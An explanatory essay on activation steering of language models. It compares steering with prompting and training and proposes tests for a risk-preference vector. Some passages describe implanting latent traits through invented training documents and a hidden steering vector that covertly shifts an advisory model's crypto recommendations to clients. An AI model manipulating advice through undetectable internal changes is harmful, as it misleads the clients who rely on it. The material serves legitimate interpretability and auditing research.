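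Steering could match or beat prompting for broad concepts, but it scored lower for the most specific ones. Prompting scored about 3.0 on each of the three models tested, averaged over all levels of detail. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a vector computed as a plain difference of averages scored 2.76 for the broadest concepts and 0.07 for the most specific, while the trained vector scored 2.94 and 1.72. "Take more risks" is a broad concept, and "accept an even bet only if the prize is at least twice the stake" is a specific one, so these results give little reason to expect a vector to make a model follow the second instruction.

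Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, suggest why prompts do better. They treat a prompt as a kind of steering and look at how it changes the activations on the text that follows. The change is large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas most steering methods, including those of Zhu and Chen and their colleagues, add the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained small models to imitate successful prompts by estimating how strongly to steer each token from its activations. This outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. None of the three tested gambling or investment, but for those tasks it seems sensible to try a vector that acts mainly where the model weighs the options.

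Steering also compares reasonably well with full training on some tasks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models judge arguments by their logic even when the conclusion is hard to believe. On Qwen-2.5-7B, steering scored 95.0 in English and training on worked examples scored 98.6. Steering was slightly ahead in other widely used languages (85.4 against 84.6) and behind in less common ones (65.3 against 70.1). But as steering suppressed the content of the arguments, performance on tests of factual knowledge dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues describe a much cleaner intervention, and the difference suggests that side effects depend more on the vector than on the method.

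### Choosing a method

| | Prompting | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | can state detailed rules, but the strength is hard to set | easy to adjust in strength, but limited to what the vector carries | depends on the examples, and a new setting usually needs another round |
| Cost | writing and testing the instruction, plus extra text in every request | finding and testing a vector for each model, then very little | data and computation at the start, then nothing extra |
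| Side effects | can activate related concepts and upset unrelated answers | vary with the vector and the dose | can spread to other judgements, though general knowledge may be unaffected |
| Persistence | while the instruction stays in the conversation | while someone adds the vector | until someone retrains the model |
| Access needed | the ability to send text | the internal activations | the weights, or a provider that offers training |

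Different users need the two kinds of precision in the first row. An economist who simulates investors with graded levels of risk aversion needs control over strength, and a vector can provide that control if it passes the control tests missing from Chen and colleagues' study. A firm that deploys a model as an adviser is more likely to need rules, for example that a client close to retirement should never put more than a fifth of her savings into shares. A prompt can state such a rule in words that anyone can read and audit.

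Most of the effort in steering goes into testing, which took Zhu and colleagues far longer than computing their vectors. Researchers who use an existing SAE can skip computing the vectors but still need to do the testing.

The effects of training persist, so a model trained to be cautious may ignore an instruction to take risks, as Mistral did after its alignment training. An operator who serves both cautious and bold clients would need a separately trained model for each group, or a model like Liu and colleagues' that responds to a description of the client. Alternatively, the operator could adjust a steering vector's strength for each request.

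Outsiders can't steer most of the strongest commercial models this way. Chen and colleagues could read GPT-5.5's answer probabilities and vary its instructions, but they could not add a vector to its activations. Their evidence that steering is smoother than prompting therefore comes entirely from a model with nine billion parameters.

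## How reliable is steering as a control on traits that drive decisions?

A steering vector can make a model take more risks on average while making it more cautious in some choices. These reversals don't show up in an average such as the steerability score for Gemma's four pairs of options. Studies of other traits, such as impatience and confidence, help explain when steering fails and what else it changes.

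### Which behaviours respond

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested the contrastive method on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour had its own set of two-option questions, such as the earlier choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. The study added each vector at layer 13 and measured how far the log-odds of the target answer moved on 500 new questions. It also counted the questions on which the vector pushed the model away from the target answer.

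Two properties of the activations predicted success, and both can be measured before any steering. One is how closely the activation differences from individual questions align with their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose the difference is (3, 1) for one question and (−3, 1) for another. Their average is (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either of them, so it represents neither question well. Behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

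The other property is how cleanly the two kinds of answer separate along the vector:

d' = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(½ · (variance₁ + variance₂))

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d' is 1, and a random impatient answer scores above a random patient one only about 76% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Behaviours with a higher d' were easier to steer.

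Rewording the examples didn't help much. Seven ways of writing them produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. The vectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The study concludes that some behaviours are too complex for a single direction to represent.

It is unclear whether a single vector can represent risk-taking. The difference between the model's activations for risky and safe choices is probably similar across similar gambles, but it may be very different for choosing shares over bonds than for choosing surgery over tablets. Measuring how closely these differences agree across such questions would show whether one vector for risk is plausible.

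### Finding the layer and the dose

Some failures may come from steering at the wrong layer. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine steering with a single vector, called rank-1 steering. They argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. The best layer varied by concept, so a study that uses one layer throughout, as the study of 36 behaviours did, can make steering look less reliable than it is.

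One study treats steering as a search over layers and doses, with a language model judging the output of each combination. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so trying nine doses at each gives 378 combinations. To narrow the search, the researchers measured the agreement between activation differences at the last token of the prompt and kept the 15 layers where it was highest. Reaching 95% of the best score found then took 39.8% fewer trials on average across three model families.

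Some concepts remained difficult even with this help. For these, different prompts agreed on a direction within each question, but the direction rotated from one question to the next. The more the direction rotated, the longer the search took (r = 0.44) and the lower the best score was (r = −0.46). These correlations leave about four-fifths of the variation unexplained, so rotation is a warning sign but isn't enough to predict that a vector will fail.

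A wider search also makes fresh test questions more important. If no combination had any real effect and the 378 scores were independent, the best score would still be almost 3 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.2 for a search over 42 layers alone.

### Small changes in dose can have large effects

Bigelow and colleagues studied how a model's answers change as the dose rises. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied both the dose of a persona vector and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. Their formula adds the two influences together:

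log-odds of the persona's answer = a + b·m + k·N^(1−α)

Here m is the dose, N is the number of examples, and a, b, k and α are fitted to the model's answers. When α is between 0 and 1, each further example has less effect than the one before. For doses left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

Because the formula works in log-odds, the probabilities follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a dose adds 2 to the log-odds of a risky choice. If the model would otherwise take the risk 0.25% of the time, the dose raises that to only 1.8%. But if the conversation has already raised the probability to 12%, the same dose raises it to 50%. A dose that looks harmless in a test with short prompts could therefore have a large effect on an agent whose earlier messages are full of successful bets.

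### Side effects from what a model has learned

Steering one trait can also bring out another. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links on purpose. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 invented documents about a character with two habits, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training alone, the model showed almost no sign of either habit.

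Steering the model towards the duck's style then made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of answers. For two other characters, the untargeted habit appeared in up to 60% and 90% of answers. The same steering did not produce these habits in a model that had not read the documents. These rates are the highest across many layers and steering strengths, and the effect appeared only in limited ranges of both.

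Hahm and colleagues tried to suppress the untargeted habit by subtracting its direction from the steering vector, but the habit still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of answers, depending on the character. A risk vector could therefore make a model less honest even if it is at right angles to a vector for dishonesty. Ordinary text might link risk-taking to dishonesty, since stories about reckless gamblers often have them lying about their debts, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. Instructing the trained model to show the targeted habit also brought out the untargeted one in about half of its answers, so the problem isn't limited to steering.

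### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Answering a question at the risk of being wrong is a gamble, and abstaining is the safe option. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered this decision in Gemma 3 27B. The model could answer each factual question by choosing an option from 1 to 4, or abstain by choosing 5. They compared 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining with 25 on which it preferred answering only weakly. The model had answered all 50 correctly, and the chosen options were balanced between the two groups, so neither accuracy nor a bias toward particular option numbers should explain the difference.

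They then tested the vector on 500 other questions. The table gives results per 100 questions at the strongest doses, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The numbers of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

| Outcome | Steered towards low confidence | Steered towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answer | 13.7 | 43.1 |
| Abstained | 66.5 | 7.0 |

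Steering towards high confidence more than tripled the number of wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small because the share of given answers that were correct fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If a correct answer earns one point, this steering raises the total score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.02 points. It may therefore be acceptable for a quiz, but not for a question about drug doses.

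A shift in confidence accounts for an estimated 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounts for 26%. This split resembles the difference between risk perception and risk attitude. A model that becomes more confident in its answers will take more chances even if its tolerance for error stays the same, so a vector that makes a model bolder may do so by making it overconfident.

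The 67% is less informative than it looks, however, because the measure of confidence includes the probability of option 5, and the model abstains exactly when option 5 is the most probable. The measure therefore partly overlaps with the decision it is supposed to explain. The vector might also just make the number "5" less likely, whatever option it labels. Giving the abstention option a different number on each question would test this.

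### Bitcoin in a portfolio

In *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, Wu (2026) steered the same model with a single SAE feature at layer 16. Wu found the feature by comparing the activations of 16,384 features on 60 prompts about Bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies, traditional finance and unrelated subjects. It was active on most of the Bitcoin prompts and on none of the other prompts.

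Without steering, Gemma preferred Bitcoin to two of seven other assets. Adding the Bitcoin feature's direction at a dose of 400 made the model prefer Bitcoin to all seven, and subtracting the direction made it prefer Bitcoin to none. These results average over both orders of the options. At this layer, more than 80% of random features changed Bitcoin's place in a ranking when injected at a high dose, so a change alone would have been weak evidence that the Bitcoin feature differed from a random one. But it had a larger effect on the pairwise choices than any of 320 random controls.

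Wu then had Gemma divide a budget among nine assets for 324 invented investors, who differed in risk tolerance, time horizon and circumstances.

| | Feature subtracted | No steering | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share in Bitcoin | 3.9% | 8.5% | 13.7% |
| Average share in all crypto | 16.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| Low-risk investors with over 15% in crypto | 9 of 108 | 33 of 108 | 46 of 108 |

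The feature has a larger effect than any of 50 random features, and the effect carries over from simple choices to a more realistic task. Adding the feature mostly replaced other crypto with Bitcoin and did not increase risk-taking uniformly. Among investors with a one-year horizon, the number with over 20% in crypto fell from 60 to 42. A vector can therefore shift financial decisions substantially through a preference for one asset, which could look like a general willingness to take risks in a test with only one risky option.

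The effect also depended heavily on the question. At the same dose, the log-odds of choosing Bitcoin rose by 2.58 when Gemma had to pick a safe asset, but fell by 0.43 when it had to pick an investment and by 0.60 when it had to choose in a crisis. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt. The formula worked for one kind of question about each persona, but it doesn't hold across Wu's financial questions, so a dose calibrated on one kind of decision may be wrong for another.

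Stronger steering damaged Gemma's performance on unrelated tasks. At a steering strength of 400, it still gave usable answers to five unrelated ranking tasks, such as ordering planets by size. At 770 it did so on only two, but it still preferred Bitcoin to all seven assets, so testing only the targeted choice would not have revealed the damage.

The result didn't carry over to every model. In each of the four sizes of Gemma 3 he tried, Wu found a feature that responded selectively to Bitcoin. But in the 12B model, only 62% of random features had a smaller steering effect than the Bitcoin feature, so this is another case where a signal can be read from a model but gives little control over it.

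### A test for a risk-steering vector

These results suggest a set of tests for any vector meant to change risk preference. The experimenter would first choose the vector, layer and dose using one set of gambles, then keep all three fixed.

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Unseen gambles of equal expected value, with new amounts and wordings | The vector tracks average payoff or details of the original gambles |
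| Every choice repeated with the options swapped | The vector favours a letter or a position |
| Random vectors, given the same search over layers and doses | Any push of that size would have changed the choices |
| The same dose with the opposite sign | The push disturbs the model and shifts its choices the same way in both directions |
| Choices in which one option is better whatever the attitude to risk | The vector makes gambling attractive at any price, or the model misreads the options |
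| Other tasks, such as insurance, portfolios and treatments | The vector works only in one game or answer format |
| Long sequences of decisions | Small shifts add up, or the dose acts more strongly as the conversation grows |

The equal-value gambles need carefully chosen amounts, because the riskier option usually has the largest number. For example, one gamble could pay $105 with 10% probability and $55 otherwise, and another could pay $75 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. Both pay $60 on average. The second has twice the standard deviation ($30 against $15), but the first has the larger top prize. The cautious chooser from earlier, with a square-root utility, prefers the first gamble, and the bold one, with a squared utility, prefers the second. A vector for boldness should therefore push the model towards the second gamble, while a vector for large numbers should push it towards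 the first.

A suitable question with a clearly better option is a choice between $100 for sure and a 50% chance of $100. No attitude to risk justifies the gamble if the chooser wants the money. The experimenter should report log-odds here as well as choices, because the check on a clearly worse investment project showed that a strong initial preference can hide a push in the wrong direction.

The opposite-sign test would have caught the vector for realised losses, which raised the average wager slightly with either sign. It can't replace swapping the options, because a push towards the letter "A" also reverses with the sign. The test shouldn't require the two effects to be equal in size, because a model that already avoids nearly every gamble has little room to become more cautious.

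In the transfer test, the vector should shift the model's choices in the intended direction on each task, which several of the gambling vectors in Gemma did not do. The experimenter should also report how many individual choices moved the wrong way, because a strong effect on a few questions could otherwise hide reversals on many others.

Multi-step behaviour matters because a modest change in each decision can compound. If steering raises the probability that an agent keeps betting from 80% to 90% per round, the probability that it is still betting after ten rounds rises from 11% to 35%. The test should therefore record bankruptcies and final balances as well as the average bet.

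Wu's study covers much of this list for a preference about one asset. It averages over option order, uses random controls, steers with both signs, and moves from pairs to portfolios. But its tasks are single rankings and allocations, so it provides little evidence about an agent that trades over many steps.

### Whose risk preference?

Even if a steering vector passed every test, someone would still have to decide how cautious the model should be. More caution is not a neutral default, because expected utility theory permits many attitudes to risk and sensible people can want different things from the same adviser. Someone who needs her savings for next month's rent has good reason to refuse a favourable bet that a wealthy investor should take. A patient with a mild illness may reject an experimental drug that a dying patient would reasonably try.

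Caution can also leave people worse off. When Wu suppressed the Bitcoin feature, eight of the investors living under capital controls ended up with less than 5% in crypto, up from one without steering. Wu flags these cases, which could matter because people in that position may need assets they can move freely. Similarly, a medical model that abstains whenever it is unsure avoids wrong answers but may leave a patient without a useful warning.

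The company that runs a model may also have different interests from the people it advises. Suppose it advises 10,000 clients, each of whom can take $40 for sure or an independent even chance of $100. If they all gamble, they will receive close to $500,000 in total instead of $400,000, so the gamble looks better to the company. But about half of the clients will get nothing, and the higher average doesn't help them unless the winners share.

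This is a reason to let the person who bears the loss set the target, within limits that a regulator or professional body might impose. A client can't interpret a dose of 400, so an adviser could ask what sure amount the client would accept in place of each of several gambles, then adjust the dose until the model's certainty equivalents match. The adviser would need to check the match for gains, losses and different stakes, because people's attitudes to risk often change between them. Developers already influence a model's attitude to risk without asking anyone. For example, alignment training made Mistral more cautious.

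Clients may not notice if someone else has chosen the level of risk a model is steered toward. Wu points out that the steered model's recommendations remain fluent and the prompt doesn't change, so no one can tell from its answers whether a steering vector exists. In his experiment, adding the feature led the model to recommend a crypto share above 15% to 13 more of the 108 low-risk investors, though their stated risk tolerance hadn't changed.

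Outside users of a closed model can't run the tests that steer it with random vectors or with the vector's sign reversed. They can still give the model gambles of equal expected value, swap the options, include clearly worse choices and follow its decisions over many steps. Those tests would show whether its behaviour suits a particular client, but not what causes it. Auditors who want to know how easily an internal change could shift the model's choices would need the weights or the developer's cooperation.
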